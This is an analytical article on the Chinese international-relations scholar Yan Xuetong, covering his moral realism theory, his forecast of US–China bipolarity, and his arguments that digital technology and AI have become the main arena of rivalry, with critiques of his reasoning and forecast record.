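# Yan Xuetong on AI, the digital age and US–China bipolar rivalry

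## Yan Xuetong, moral realism and the forecast of a two-power world (to 2019)

Yan Xuetong (阎学通, born 1952) is a Chinese scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since the early 2010s he has argued that the United States and China are becoming the world's only two superpowers, that nuclear weapons will keep them from fighting each other directly, and that they will compete mainly through economics and technology. In his later work, he gives digital technology, and then artificial intelligence, a growing role in that competition. Yan is a theorist of great-power politics with no background in AI research. He bases his statements about AI on an older theory of why powers rise and fall, and on a forecast of a two-power world that at first did not include AI.

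### Career and official ties

Yan received his doctorate in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992. He trained there under Kenneth Waltz, whose version of realism explains state behaviour mainly by the distribution of power among states. Before and after Berkeley he worked at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. *China's Rise and IR Theory*, a podcast from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Study of Contemporary China, calls it the country's premier government-connected institute in the field. A biographical note to *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 2)*, in the newsletter Sinification, dates his research posts there to 1982–84 and 1992–2000 and identifies the institutes as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

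He joined Tsinghua in 2000 and later headed its Institute of International Relations. According to Peking University's *YAN Xuetong* (2025), he was also secretary-general of the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing, from 2012 to 2023. He has since given up both posts. A Tsinghua University page now lists him as a distinguished professor and as both "Honorary Dean" and "Honorary President" of the institute, evidently two translations of the same title. He remains active and moderated the session on the Middle East at the July 2026 forum, according to Tsinghua University's *14th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua*.

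Yan's ties to the state go beyond his first employer. He belongs to the Communist Party, and ChinaFile's *Yan Xuetong* lists him as a member of the Ministry of Commerce's consultation committee. Senior officials attend the forum he ran for a decade, and China's vice president, Han Zheng, opened its 2026 meeting. Yet Yan contradicts the government in print on matters it cares about. The government has kept to a principle of non-alliance since 1982, but in *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*, a New York Times interview, Yan (2016) said that the principle no longer served China's interests and that the country had only one real ally, Pakistan. The government also insists that China is a developing country, while Yan has for years told Chinese readers that it is about to become a superpower. Some observers call him a "liberal hawk" because he wants China to assert itself more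 abroad and reform more at home. His writings show what a well-connected scholar thinks and can publish in China, but they are poor evidence of what the leadership intends.

### Moral realism

Realism in international relations starts from the premise that no authority stands above states. Nobody can enforce a promise between two governments, so each has to look after its own security, and power tends to count for more than law or good intentions. Most realists therefore explain the rise and fall of states by material factors such as wealth, population and armies. Yan accepts the premise but thinks this explanation is incomplete. He calls his own theory moral realism, which is unrelated to the position of that name in ethics.

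In an abstract of his theory, Yan asks how a rising state can displace a dominant one while it is still behind in economic base, technical invention, education and military strength. He argues that a state's strength determines its interests, so a great power can hardly avoid having a plan to lead the world, while a small country has no use for one. How a state pursues its interests depends on its type of leadership, which he classifies at the national level as inactive, conservative, proactive or aggressive. Yan (2017), in *Moral Realism and the Security Strategy for Rising China*, defines political leadership as the direction, capability and determination a government shows in reforming its policy to meet new challenges. Two states of similar strength can thus become unequal if only one government keeps reforming.

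In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan judges a government by whether it meets its responsibilities at home and maintains its strategic credibility abroad, meaning other states' trust that it will keep its commitments. His case for moral conduct is practical. Moral conduct builds credibility, which gives a state authority over others, and that authority adds to its power. When a great power keeps a difficult pledge to a partner, other governments become more willing to side with it, and their support adds to its strength.

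Yan (2015), in *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One*, wrote the theory down as a formula for comprehensive national power, a state's combined strength:

comprehensive national power = political might × (military might + economic might + cultural might)

Because the formula multiplies the other three terms by political might, doubling political might doubles the total. If each of the three terms in brackets is 10 and political might is 1, the total is 30. Doubling the economy alone raises it to 40, while doubling political might raises it to 60. Yan used the formula to explain how China's power could be growing faster after 2012 even though its economy was slowing. He argued that an anti-corruption campaign and a more active foreign policy had raised China's political might. He offered no unit for that term, and part of his evidence was alarmed foreign talk of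 a "Chinese century". Without an independent measure of political might, a defender of the formula can choose a value that fits almost any outcome.

Yan ranks international leadership by its morality, with "humane authority" (*wangdao*) as the best kind. The idea comes from Chinese thinkers of the centuries before the Qin state unified the country in 221 BC, above all the Confucian philosopher Xunzi, whom Yan's team began to study in 2005. Those thinkers wrote about a world of rival states, which makes them useful to a modern theorist of rivalry. A humane authority practises the values it recommends to others. Next comes a hegemon, which keeps faith with its allies but applies a different standard to its rivals, and then a tyranny, which has no moral standing. In the 2016 interview Yan applied the idea to North Korea's nuclear tests. He considered sanctions alone a hegemon's answer, and said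 that under humane authority China and the United States would guarantee North Korea's security in return for disarmament. He also applied the idea to domestic politics, praising the officials of ancient China who could criticise the emperor to his face without punishment. He called that system a more efficient way to correct strategic mistakes than freedom of speech.

Scholars have questioned most sharply what Yan means by "moral". In a 2024 article, Toni Erskine and Liane Hartnett argue that he leaves unclear whether the state has value in itself or only as a means to something else. Their article belongs to a symposium that Lu, Ren and colleagues introduce in *Debating the Chinese School(s) of IR Theory*. If the state's success is the final aim, then decency abroad is a technique for gaining support, and a government could drop it whenever it stopped working. If the state matters because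 of what it does for people, a rise that harmed them would be a failure even if it ended in world leadership. Lu and colleagues note that Victoria Tin-bor Hui has also criticized the theory's historical basis, objecting to the step from selected philosophical traditions to claims about how states behave.

Yan replies to his critics that moral realism describes and explains, and that it applies to any major power. He counts Franklin Roosevelt's administration as a humane authority and Nazi Germany as a tyranny. This answers the suspicion that the theory is an argument for Chinese leadership. It is a weaker answer to Erskine and Hartnett's point, because an explanatory theory still needs a way to recognise moral leadership before the contest is over, or the label will tend to go to whoever wins.

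### From one superpower to two

Bipolarity is a distribution of power in which two states, not necessarily equal, are far stronger than all the others. Yan has always described China as the junior superpower. In *A world order without a leader*, an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, he described the move to bipolarity as two simultaneous trends, with China narrowing the gap with the United States and both countries pulling away from everyone else. The second trend is important to his forecast because it can continue even if the first stalls.

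Few people accepted Yan's forecast at first. In December 2011 he argued in the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, that a world of one superpower and many strong powers was turning into a world of two superpowers. Of 13,283 people who answered an online poll about the article, 7.8% agreed that China would become a superpower and 87.6% did not. A year later Yan (2012), in *The Weakening of the Unipolar Configuration*, predicted that the shift would happen within ten years. China's output was then about half of America's, and he argued that the two would draw level within the decade if China grew at 8.5% a year and America at less than 3.8%. At growth rates of 8.5% and 3.8%, China would have reached only about 78% of American output after ten years, so the claim also needed slower American growth or a stronger Chinese currency. Yan added that China might change the balance of material power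 by itself, but could not make the world bipolar without a formal alliance with Russia.

The fullest version is a book that came out in Chinese in July 2013 and in English as Yan (2019), *Inertia of History*. Its two main predictions were that China would be a superpower by 2023 and that a bipolar order would have formed by then. Yan mocked colleagues who forecast for "the foreseeable future", a phrase that can cover thirty days or thirty years, and set himself a fixed date. He also proposed a scale for judging forecasters: 65% of predictions correct shows that the method is scientific, 75% makes the forecasts worth consulting, and 85% makes them good enough to act on. (A decade later he scored his own at 82.3%, according to The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong*.)

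Yan based the book's economic case on assumed annual growth of roughly 8% for China and 2% for the United States. At those rates, China's economy would reach $17 trillion by the end of 2023, or $20 trillion if the yuan gained a fifth in value, against $19 trillion for the United States. He also used some odd evidence, treating the Olympic medal table as an indicator of national strength and China's second place in London in 2012 as a true sign of its power. His main argument, though, was about reform. He wrote that China had grown since 1978 because the government kept handing control of economic and social life back to society, and that it had yet to do so in rail, airlines, energy, telecommunications and education. The leaders who took office in 2012 had lived through the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966–76, and he trusted them to continue the reforms.

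They did not do so to the extent he expected. In the foreword to the English edition, Yan conceded that growth had been below his 7% floor since 2015 and that his currency forecast was also becoming unlikely to come true. He said he had not believed that the ultra-leftist politics of the Cultural Revolution could return to prominence. His own theory should have made him most careful on this point. Moral realism explains national success by political leadership, yet he states in the book that he treats China's domestic politics as a constant. Yan could fairly answer that the theory explains the error, since weaker reform did bring weaker growth. But explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it, and the episode suggests that moral realism cannot forecast much unless someone first predicts what kind of leadership a country will have.

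The slowdown mattered less to his main prediction, that the world would become bipolar. In the 2015 commentary, Yan acknowledged that although China's economy had passed 60% of the size of America's, its political and cultural influence stopped at the western Pacific, and its armed forces, its weakest area, could do little beyond defending the country's perimeter. The United States had about 60 allies, while China had 58 "cooperative partnerships", one of them with the United States. He still thought a world with two poles was more likely than one with a single pole or many, because no third country was catching up with the United States and China. India, the usual candidate for a third pole, had less than an eighth of America's comprehensive power by his estimate and was falling further behind in absolute terms.

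### The uneasy peace

By the time Yan wrote *The Age of Uneasy Peace* for the January/February 2019 issue of Foreign Affairs, he took bipolarity as given and was asking what kind of order it would be. He admitted that the material gap between the United States and China had hardly narrowed in recent years. But the United States under Donald Trump was giving up the leadership that other states had come to expect of it, and both countries were moving further ahead of the rest. Yan expected American defence spending to reach perhaps $800 billion by 2023 and Chinese spending to pass $300 billion, with no other power above $80 billion.

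Yan had called an alliance with Russia indispensable in 2012, but it plays no part in this argument. He noted that China still avoided alliances and that the world was becoming bipolar anyway, driven by "raw economic and military clout". He also thought that whether America regained its willingness to lead would make little difference to this outcome. This is compatible with his view that leadership explains history if material strength determines how many superpowers there are and leadership determines which of them gains on the other.

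Yan uses "uneasy peace" to describe relations that are tense and competitive but stop short of direct war. He had already rejected the comparison with the Cold War in 2015, writing that that conflict combined nuclear deterrence with an ideological struggle fought mainly through proxy wars, and that only the deterrence remained. He argues that neither country can build a missile shield good enough to stop every warhead, so whichever strikes first must expect a devastating reply. Better shields do not change this, because each side responds by improving the forces it would use to retaliate. Knowing this, both governments will arm and compete but take care to stop a crisis before it becomes a war. In *Yan Xuetong's press briefing ahead of 13th World Peace Forum* (The East is Read, 2025), he gave the same reason for doubting that American strikes on Iran would lead to a world war.

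Yan thought the superpowers' caution might embolden smaller states to settle local disputes by force, and that Russia might not shy away from war in eastern Europe. He also considered proxy wars possible. Taiwan was the main exception to his expectation of peace between the superpowers. He wrote that a referendum on independence there could lead to a Chinese attack, American help for the island and then a full-scale war between China and the United States. In his account, deterrence makes such a war unlikely but does not rule it out.

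Yan ranked a second restraint on war above nuclear weapons, although readers give it less attention. He argued that China's leaders knew how much they gained from existing conditions, especially access to foreign markets, and would not risk those gains unless core interests were at stake. This restraint is more fragile than nuclear deterrence, which does not depend on trade, because the wish to protect export markets weakens as those markets close.

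He expected other countries to hedge, siding with Washington on some issues and Beijing on others. Australia, India and Japan already backed American strategy in the region while keeping close trade and investment ties with China. The superpowers would compete over "consumer markets and technological advantages", since neither would have a fixed bloc to lead or an ideology it could spread widely.

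Technology therefore mattered in Yan's 2019 essay, as it had in 2015, when he named scientific and technological innovation and the search for friends as the two means by which the powers would compete. But he discussed it only in general terms in 2019. He expected innovation to become the main source of wealth and governments to guard their intellectual property more closely as a result. He listed intellectual property with trade, investment, employment and exchange rates as subjects the two powers would argue about. He mentioned cybersecurity once, among the issues that Beijing would avoid pressing for fear of war. He did not mention artificial intelligence, and he put digital technology at the centre of the rivalry only in a paper the following year.

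## The 2020 argument that digital technology has replaced ideology as the main contest

Yan (2020), in *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age*, dates the start of the US–China bipolar rivalry to 2019 and argues that the two countries compete mainly over digital technology, whereas ideology drove the Cold War. He argues that digital technology had, in the previous fifteen years, given states new ways to protect themselves, grow rich and win support abroad. Yan thought competition in cyberspace already mattered more to the leading powers than competition over territory, and he expected the world to stay bipolar for at least two decades.

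The paper opened the autumn 2020 issue of The Chinese Journal of International Politics (2020), which Yan edited, and he presented its argument that autumn to audiences in Delhi and at Harvard. He does not mention artificial intelligence in the abstract, and he hardly discussed it in his talks that year. The technologies he had in mind were mobile networks, online business and cyberattacks. According to *Implications of China-US Competition in the Digital Age* (2020), the Institute of Chinese Studies' summary of the Delhi talk, he answered a question about military AI by saying that more advanced weapons would kill fewer people and do more damage to weapons and buildings, and that nuclear deterrence would still prevent a full-scale war between major powers.

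### Security, wealth and support

Yan told the Delhi audience that cybersecurity was already the most important national security issue, because states attack each other's computer systems every day. At Harvard, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age*, he said that a country's security now depended on cyber protection and no longer on troops, bases and naval forces. His example was Stuxnet, the computer virus that struck Iran's nuclear programme. He overstated the damage when he said it had destroyed a nuclear laboratory; it broke centrifuges that Iran later replaced. Still, the case shows why such attacks appeal to governments, which can use them to damage a rival's installations without killing anyone, and so with less risk of starting a war.

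Yan (2021) developed the point in *Avoiding War, but Always Worried*, an essay that the website China-US Focus published on 28 December 2021 and the Chinese news organisation Caixin ran on 7 January 2022 as *The Uneasy Peace of Sino-U.S. Competition*. He wrote that no war can improve cybersecurity, which is a good reason to doubt that either power would start one to protect its networks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a war could start by escalation. An attack that cut off a city's electricity or blinded a missile-warning system could provoke a military reply, and Yan thinks the two governments will find it harder to manage cyberattacks than to prevent a proxy war.

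In Delhi, Yan said that the digital economy, which rests on data, networks and software, accounted for more than 50% of output in the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and France, and had grown about 2.5 times as fast as the world economy over fifteen years. Whichever country dominates it will therefore dominate the world economy, Yan (2020) argued in *China-US competition in digital era*, an article for the Global Times. He also argues that digital innovation creates wealth faster than conquest does, and that data, unlike oil, accumulates with use. He concludes that economic competition will not drive the two powers to war.

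Estimates that put the digital share of the economy above half depend on a broad definition, which counts what digital tools add to factories and shops as well as the technology industry itself. Yan said he was using this definition in 2021, when he put the share at more than half for the United States and nearly 40% for China. The difference in growth rates cannot last through Yan's two decades. If the world economy grows at 3% a year and its digital part at 7.5%, a digital share of 50% reaches 100% in about sixteen years.

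Digital wealth also depends on particular places. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so the island the two powers are most likely to fight over is also one of the most valuable sites in the digital economy. A war would probably destroy those factories, which supports Yan's view that conquest brings little benefit, but not his view that territory matters much less than it used to.

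Technology can also win over other governments. A country that builds its mobile network with one superpower's equipment needs the supplier for years of repairs and updates, and other purchases tend to follow. According to the Institute of Chinese Studies' abstract of the Delhi talk, Yan expected China and the United States to compete for "international digital markets and political friends" and to treat each country according to its policy on communications technology. He thought East Asia would be the core region of this competition, and would replace Europe as the centre of the world within ten years, because it would have the largest share of the digital economy. In a 2020 interview with Caixin, *China and the U.S. Won't Go to War*, he advised China to put digital networks ahead of roads and railways in its projects abroad. Di Dongsheng, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, has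 since made a similar case for AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, he urges the government to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss.

### 5G and the struggle over standards

Yan's main example is 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Phones and base stations from different makers work together only if they follow the same technical standards, which companies negotiate in international bodies. A company that gets its patented methods into a standard can charge its rivals for using them and has a head start in building the equipment.

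In January 2020 Yan judged China's 5G technology to be level with America's or slightly ahead, although the United States had the larger digital economy and better internet technology. He thought the two countries' trade talks were no longer really about the American deficit, and that Washington was using them to slow Chinese innovation in communications. He compared the contest over 5G rules to the stalemate between Airbus and Boeing, since neither country could write global rules without the other.

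An episode that spring supports the comparison. About a year after Washington shut the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei out of the American market, the Commerce Department was reportedly drafting a rule to let American companies join standards bodies that Huawei belonged to. If those companies had stayed out, Huawei would have had more influence over the standards.

The United States had more leverage over who bought the equipment. Huawei had signed more 5G contracts than any other company by 2021, half of them for networks in Europe, according to *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital*. But the United States had for some time threatened to stop sharing intelligence with partners that relied on Huawei, and in 2020 Britain announced a ban on Chinese 5G technology. Huawei's technical lead did not win Britain over, because Britain also had to protect its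 alliance with the United States. The struggle over standards has since moved to AI, where global norms and institutions do not yet exist. In *Strategic technology competition revisited*, Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin examine why and how China is trying to set them.

### Few proxy wars, and hedging by other states

If neither security nor wealth depends mainly on land, the superpowers have less reason to fight proxy wars over it. Yan told Caixin that they might still want to use such wars, but that "it's not a feasible way to compete in a digital era". He pointed out in Delhi that China had not fought a proxy war since 1979 and that the United States was withdrawing troops from Iraq and Afghanistan. He was also more confident about Taiwan than he had been in 2019. He said in May 2020 that all parties had their forces under strict control, and he later credited the online summit between the two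 presidents in November 2021 with reducing the danger of an accidental war, though one summit is weak evidence for that.

His reasoning also applies poorly to other powers. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, well into what Yan calls the digital age, and seized territory there. The United States and its allies armed Ukraine. Yan had allowed for a Russian war in eastern Europe. In The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong on the era of regression in international politics*, he cites Russia's weaker cyber capabilities compared with NATO's as a sign of how much cybersecurity now matters, but Russia still chose to fight for land.

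Yan expected that even if the superpowers remained at peace, there would be broken agreements, double dealing, cyberattacks and technology decoupling, in which states cut the supply and research ties between them. In *Will the World Move Into a New Cold War After the Pandemic?*, Yan (2020) called this "an order of bad faith" and blamed it mainly on the lack of a global leader. He also expected governments to claim more sovereignty over cyberspace and digital currencies, and to tighten national control of goods with both civilian and military uses.

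He still expected most other countries to hedge, for example by working with China on economic issues and with the United States on security. He told the Harvard audience that labels such as "the West" and "the South" would give way to digital ones such as "digitalized" and "under-connected". In Delhi he said he doubted that the digital economy would split in two. He expected several groups, not necessarily based on geography, such as a supply chain that Germany, Japan, India and Australia were planning and another that would join China, Russia, Pakistan, South-East Asia and South Korea.

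Digital technology may make this kind of hedging harder, though. A government can buy Chinese machinery and host American troops because the two decisions are separate. But choosing a supplier for its mobile network is both an economic and a security decision, and the American threat over intelligence sharing forced some governments to treat it that way. Sebastian Contin Trillo-Figueroa, an analyst at the University of Hong Kong, goes further in a December 2025 article for China-US Focus, arguing that other countries now orbit the two powers while keeping up a "fiction of choice and autonomy".

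### Two mentalities and insecure governments

Yan argues that a "Cold War mentality" and a "digital mentality" will influence the same governments at the same time, and that the mixture will produce the uneasy peace. His contrasts between the Cold War and the digital age suggest that the first mentality leads officials to focus on ideological enemies, allies and territory, and the second on networks and technological advantage. The American campaign against Huawei fits this description, since Washington was worried about who controlled the networks and turned to its old allies for help.

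Beijing also uses the phrase "Cold War mentality" to condemn American restrictions on technology, so the term is hardly neutral. But Yan applies it to states in general, and he ended the Delhi talk by urging policymakers to give up that mentality.

In the 2021 essay he adds a domestic source of unease, arguing that digital technology threatens regime security (a government's hold on power) as well as national security. The digital economy speeds up social polarisation and increases public discontent with governments. Cyberattacks deepen political divisions, and social media can turn opinion against a government almost instantly. Leaders therefore make foreign policy more often with their own political survival in mind. Threats to their survival are harder to foresee than threats to the country, so their foreign policy also becomes harder to predict.

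Yan gives no cases, and he does not show that regime security drives American or Chinese policy more than it did before social media. If he is right, however, the point weakens his forecast of peace more than he admits. A government can count its rival's warheads and estimate the destruction a nuclear war would cause, but it is much harder to judge how a leader facing protests at home will respond to a collision at sea. The argument could also make ideology important again, because a government that fears losing power has good reason to treat foreign political ideas as a threat.

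### Whether this is a new Cold War

The dispute is partly about definitions. In Delhi, Yan kept to his older definition of a cold war as an ideological struggle fought through proxies. A rivalry with few proxy wars cannot be a cold war by that definition, however hostile it becomes. Writers who see a new Cold War usually mean something looser, such as an ideological divide with emerging coalitions and competition for influence in poorer countries. Whether ideology still drives policy matters more for Yan's theory than which definition is used.

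Yan thinks ideology is not the main contest between the United States and China. He argued in 2020 that the Trump administration opposed liberalism and used ideology only as an instrument against China, while China wanted to avoid an ideological confrontation. In 2021 he wrote that Biden was trying to keep Western democracy from shrinking, not to spread it. He expected many ideologies to compete rather than two, among them populism, liberalism, authoritarianism, socialism and nationalism. In a later piece for China-US Focus, he argued that neither side could win through ideological expansion in the digital age.

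Christopher Layne, an American realist, disagreed with Yan in the same issue of the journal. His article, *Preventing the China-U.S. Cold War from Turning Hot*, followed Yan's, and he made a similar case in *How America Can Stop Its Rivalry With China From Spinning Into War*, published in The National Interest. Layne thought old-fashioned statecraft could keep even an intense rivalry from ending in war, but that Washington was coming to see this one as American liberalism against Chinese communism. He cited a July 2020 speech in which Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, called Xi Jinping a "true believer in a bankrupt totalitarian ideology". Layne argued that demonising the other side is all too easy once a rivalry becomes ideological, and he saw a high probability that this cold war would become a real war.

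Yan and Layne both treat the rivalry as fundamentally a contest for power. Layne is more convincing about language, because language used as an instrument can still have effects. A president who persuades voters that China is the enemy of freedom leaves the next president less room to compromise. Yan seems to have partly expected this, since he predicted before the 2020 election that Biden would put pressure on China over politics and human rights.

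AI has since tied ideology and technology more closely together. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications, along with major policy documents, that use the phrase "AI cold war", and traces the phrase to an October 2018 article in Wired. It finds that officials and commentators who accept the idea see AI as key to both national security and ideological competition. Some expect AI to shape the contest between democracies and authoritarian governments because governments can use it for surveillance. Critics say the phrase exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors, some of which want lighter regulation.

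A review of what people write cannot establish why governments act, and the critics' explanation that ideology is a cover for commercial interests partly supports Yan's argument. But people who want America to lead in AI so that democracies prevail want the technology for ideological reasons, so for them it has not replaced ideology.

Some of Yan's own later statements also suggest that ideology still matters. In a July 2021 essay republished by the media-monitoring group MEMRI (2021), he expected China to foster an ideological environment that suited its rise. In the piece translated by The East is Read, he presented Britain's 5G ban as part of an ideological confrontation that spread to other areas after the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. On that account, ideology helped bring about the ban, which belongs to his main example of technological competition.

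A weaker version of Yan's claim holds up well: the two powers compete mainly over technology, while ideology affects whom they trust with it. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, would accept at least the first part, since he calls technology "the central front in U.S.-Chinese competition" in *The Tech High Ground* (2026).

### The same starting line

Yan thought this kind of competition suited China. He accepted that the United States was more advanced in almost all areas, but wrote in the Global Times that network technologies go through cycles of less than ten years, and that each time a new one appears the two countries "begin at the same starting line". An American lead in one generation would then count for little in the next.

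The claim that a new generation of technology cancels earlier leads fits mobile networks fairly well. Operators buy new equipment for each generation, which gives a challenger a regular chance to displace the leader. But companies carry their engineers, patents and customers from one generation to the next. Yan told Caixin that the United States would concentrate on 6G and was trying to stall Chinese 5G in the meantime. If a new generation cancelled earlier leads, Washington would have gained much less from stalling 5G.

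This argument does not fit advanced chips well. Each generation depends on machines, designs and manufacturing experience from the one before, so a country that falls behind cannot simply wait for the next. American policy relies on this, because export controls would achieve little if China could start level with every new generation. Washington restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for tighter controls on chips.

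The evidence on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, supports Yan better. He and Heeks cite a 2024 count of 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China. In *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* ("The gap in frontier models is only 2.7%"), Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng (2026) wrote that the two countries were running side by side. Both work at Renmin University and were arguing for cooperation in China Daily, a state newspaper. Any single percentage also depends on the tests used. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models still come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models.

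A lag of months is short compared with Yan's ten-year cycle, so he was right that an American lead in digital technology need not last. His explanation, that the two countries started level, holds up less well, because China started behind in these models and then caught up most of the way.

In support of his forecast, Yan also argued in the same article that a lasting ability to innovate mattered more than a one-time technical advantage, and that this ability depended on how well a government could reform. This argument applies moral realism to technology, since reform raises a country's capacity for innovation and backward policies lower it. The contest is therefore partly about which country slows down faster. In Delhi he said that if two countries spend the same on research, the one with more qualified engineers and scientists will come out ahead, which makes education and the recruitment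 of talent decisive. He saw American decoupling partly as an attempt to stop Chinese scientists from learning in the United States and taking their skills home.

China's progress in AI poses a problem for this argument. Reform had already fallen short of his hopes by 2019, yet Chinese developers later came within months of their leading American rivals. He could reply that innovation depends on reform in science and education, and that China did better there than in its politics or state-owned industries. That would be a narrower theory than the one he proposed in 2020, which concerned a government's ability to reform in general.

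## Data, generative AI and the changing forecast of the power gap, 2021 to 2026

In *Counter-Globalization and China's Foreign Policy Option*, Yan (2024) connected generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, to his earlier argument that data grows as people use it. He also explained how this man-made resource turns into wealth. A company needs technology to collect data, which it then processes, sorts and uses in the products or services it sells. Customers produce new data when they use what they bought, and the cycle repeats.

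A ride-hailing company, for example, records its trips and uses the data to predict where people will want cars, which shortens their waits. Shorter waits attract more passengers, whose trips the company also records. Yan thinks that this cycle explains why the digital economy grows "exponentially faster", and that China cannot compete with the United States economically unless it makes the cycle work.

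However, the cycle can work without producing exponential growth. Exponential growth would require each round to increase a company's useful data by a constant proportion, and extra data usually becomes less useful as it accumulates. For example, a ride-hailing company learns much less about a city from its ten-millionth trip than from its thousandth.

Yan wrote only one sentence about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, saying that it and similar systems had shown that "individuals can produce like factories" by combining their own brains with AI assistance. He offered no figures, and the comparison fits programming or translation better than manufacturing. It also leaves open whether a country needs to develop the best AI or only to use AI widely. Araya and He (2024), in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI*, think the United States has a strong lead in discovery but China may well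 dominate the industrial use of AI. If AI raises output in the way Yan suggests, wide use could matter more for wealth than a lead of a few months in research.

His cycle describes part of how AI improves. Chatbot users show developers what they want, and models can write new problems in mathematics or programming whose answers a computer can check. But developers usually enlarge a model as they give it more data, and doubling both roughly quadruples the computation for training. More data therefore increases the demand for chips and electricity. Companies must compete for these scarce resources, whereas they can train models on the same text at the same time.

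The United States and China are short of different inputs to AI. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, while China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. China also has more than three times as many research and development staff, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank (Shen Sheng, 2026, *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*). In 2020 Yan inferred from the abundance of data that economic competition would not drive the two powers to war. That inference is weaker for AI, because each government can gain by denying the other a scarce input.

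Yan concluded that China would hurt itself if it concentrated on ideology and neglected technology, because changing another country's regime does not make a power technologically superior. He added that China's political system, which centres on the leadership of the Communist Party, is too particular to export. Two years later, he described Beijing's aims somewhat differently. In *The Desired Global Order from Beijing's Perspective*, Yan and Sun (2026) write that Beijing believes its model of modernisation appeals to most states in the Global South, the poorer countries outside the West, and that it wants the world to accept alternatives to the Western model. They mention doubts, in China and abroad, about whether the Chinese model would work elsewhere. Offering a model is milder than the Soviet practice of spreading a system, but it is still a form of ideological competition.

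### Two poles or many

In the 2024 essay, Yan put the American share of world output at 24% and the Chinese share at 17.7%, with every other major power at less than a quarter of China's share, which would be at most about 4.4% of world output. On these figures China's economy was about 74% the size of America's, but Yan's claim depends on the gap between China and the third-largest economy. If China's share fell to 12%, half of America's, it would still be more than two and a half times the third-largest economy's share.

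Yan's result depends on his choice to compare single states at market exchange rates. He therefore doesn't count the European Union as a pole, though its members together produce about as much as China. This is reasonable, because the Union has no army or fully common foreign policy. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy passed America's as early as 2014, and India's is more than a third of China's. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, but they understate what it can pay for at home, including soldiers and engineers.

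Araya and He expect AI to help produce a multipolar order. They point to the relative decline of American influence and the growing weight of Brazil, India, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. They also expect more states to develop or buy AI-driven weapons, which will make older military equipment vulnerable. Yet they describe the United States and China as the main drivers of research in AI and robotics, and report that China has filed more than six times as many patent applications for generative AI as the United States. Most of their case for multipolarity therefore rests on AI spreading to countries that use it. A country that buys armed drones can become harder to attack, and may win a local war, without narrowing its gap with the two countries that lead AI development.

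In a 2024 interview, Yan dismissed multipolarity as "a wish, not a reality", according to Sinification's *Yan Xuetong on Trump, US-China and the World in 2034 (Part 2)*. He thought middle powers were better off with two superpowers than with one, because they had more bargaining power. In a speech that Barta24 discusses in *China's Bipolarity Theory*, he tried to explain why so few governments use the word "bipolar". He said that Americans avoid it because it would mean admitting that China is their equal, while Russia, India, Japan, Brazil and the Europeans are happy to talk of multipolarity. This may explain the diplomatic language, but it doesn't show that the world is bipolar.

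The measurements support Yan's view, at least in Asia. In the Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index for 2026, which scores countries on their resources and influence in the region, the United States has 78.9 points, China 73.6 and India, in third place, 40.5. India is further behind in economic capability, with 26.4 points against about 86 for each of the two leaders. But a regional index cannot settle the question for the whole world, and it gives little weight to what Brazil or the European countries can do outside Asia.

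China's government publicly disagrees with Yan. He and Sun write that Beijing holds to the principle of multipolarity and rejects a "G2", an arrangement in which China and the United States would run world affairs together. Other well-connected Chinese scholars have moved closer to Yan's view. Wang (2026) reports in *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace* that Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, argues that a G2 already exists in practice. Zheng's claim goes further than Yan's, since two states can be far stronger than all others without managing anything jointly.

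### The score for the 2013 book

Yan's confidence in bipolarity rests partly on his assessment of his earlier forecasts. In January 2024 he reviewed the predictions in *Inertia of History* at a seminar at Tsinghua. According to The East is Read's translation of his account, the book contained 298 predictions. He could not judge two of them because data for 2023 was missing. He counted 243.5 of the other 296 as correct, or 82.3%. The half comes from a prediction that China and the United States would have the most internet users, which was half right because India overtook the United States in 2022.

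Yan acknowledged that he had overestimated China's growth, which he put down to national pride. He had expected Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to seek better relations with a stronger China, but they became less cooperative. He had also failed to foresee the rise of populism, Russia becoming North Korea's most important partner, and the war between Israel and Hamas. In a December 2023 interview, which Sinification translated in *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 1)*, he said he was most surprised that the United States had become the main force undermining liberal norms. He had relied on the theory that a leading power defends the rules it made.

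Yan attributed many of the errors to underestimating how much leaders could change events. This is an awkward admission for the founder of moral realism. The book did better on the relative strength of the major powers, which changes slowly and which most realists would also have tried to forecast.

The score of 82.3% is hard to interpret because Yan gives nothing to compare it with. Suppose 200 of the 296 predictions were safe, such as predicting that a large economy would stay large, and 95% of those came true. He would then have scored 190 on the safe predictions and 53.5 on the other 96, or 56%. That could be a poor result or an excellent one, depending on how unlikely those 96 events looked in 2013.

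Yan compared his score with the accuracy of weather forecasts, which he put at above 95% for one day ahead and around 70% for four days. But meteorologists also test their forecasts against simple rules, such as assuming tomorrow will be like today, and credit a method only with its improvement over them. The equivalent test for Yan would count how many of the 296 predictions someone would have got right by assuming the trends of 2013 would continue.

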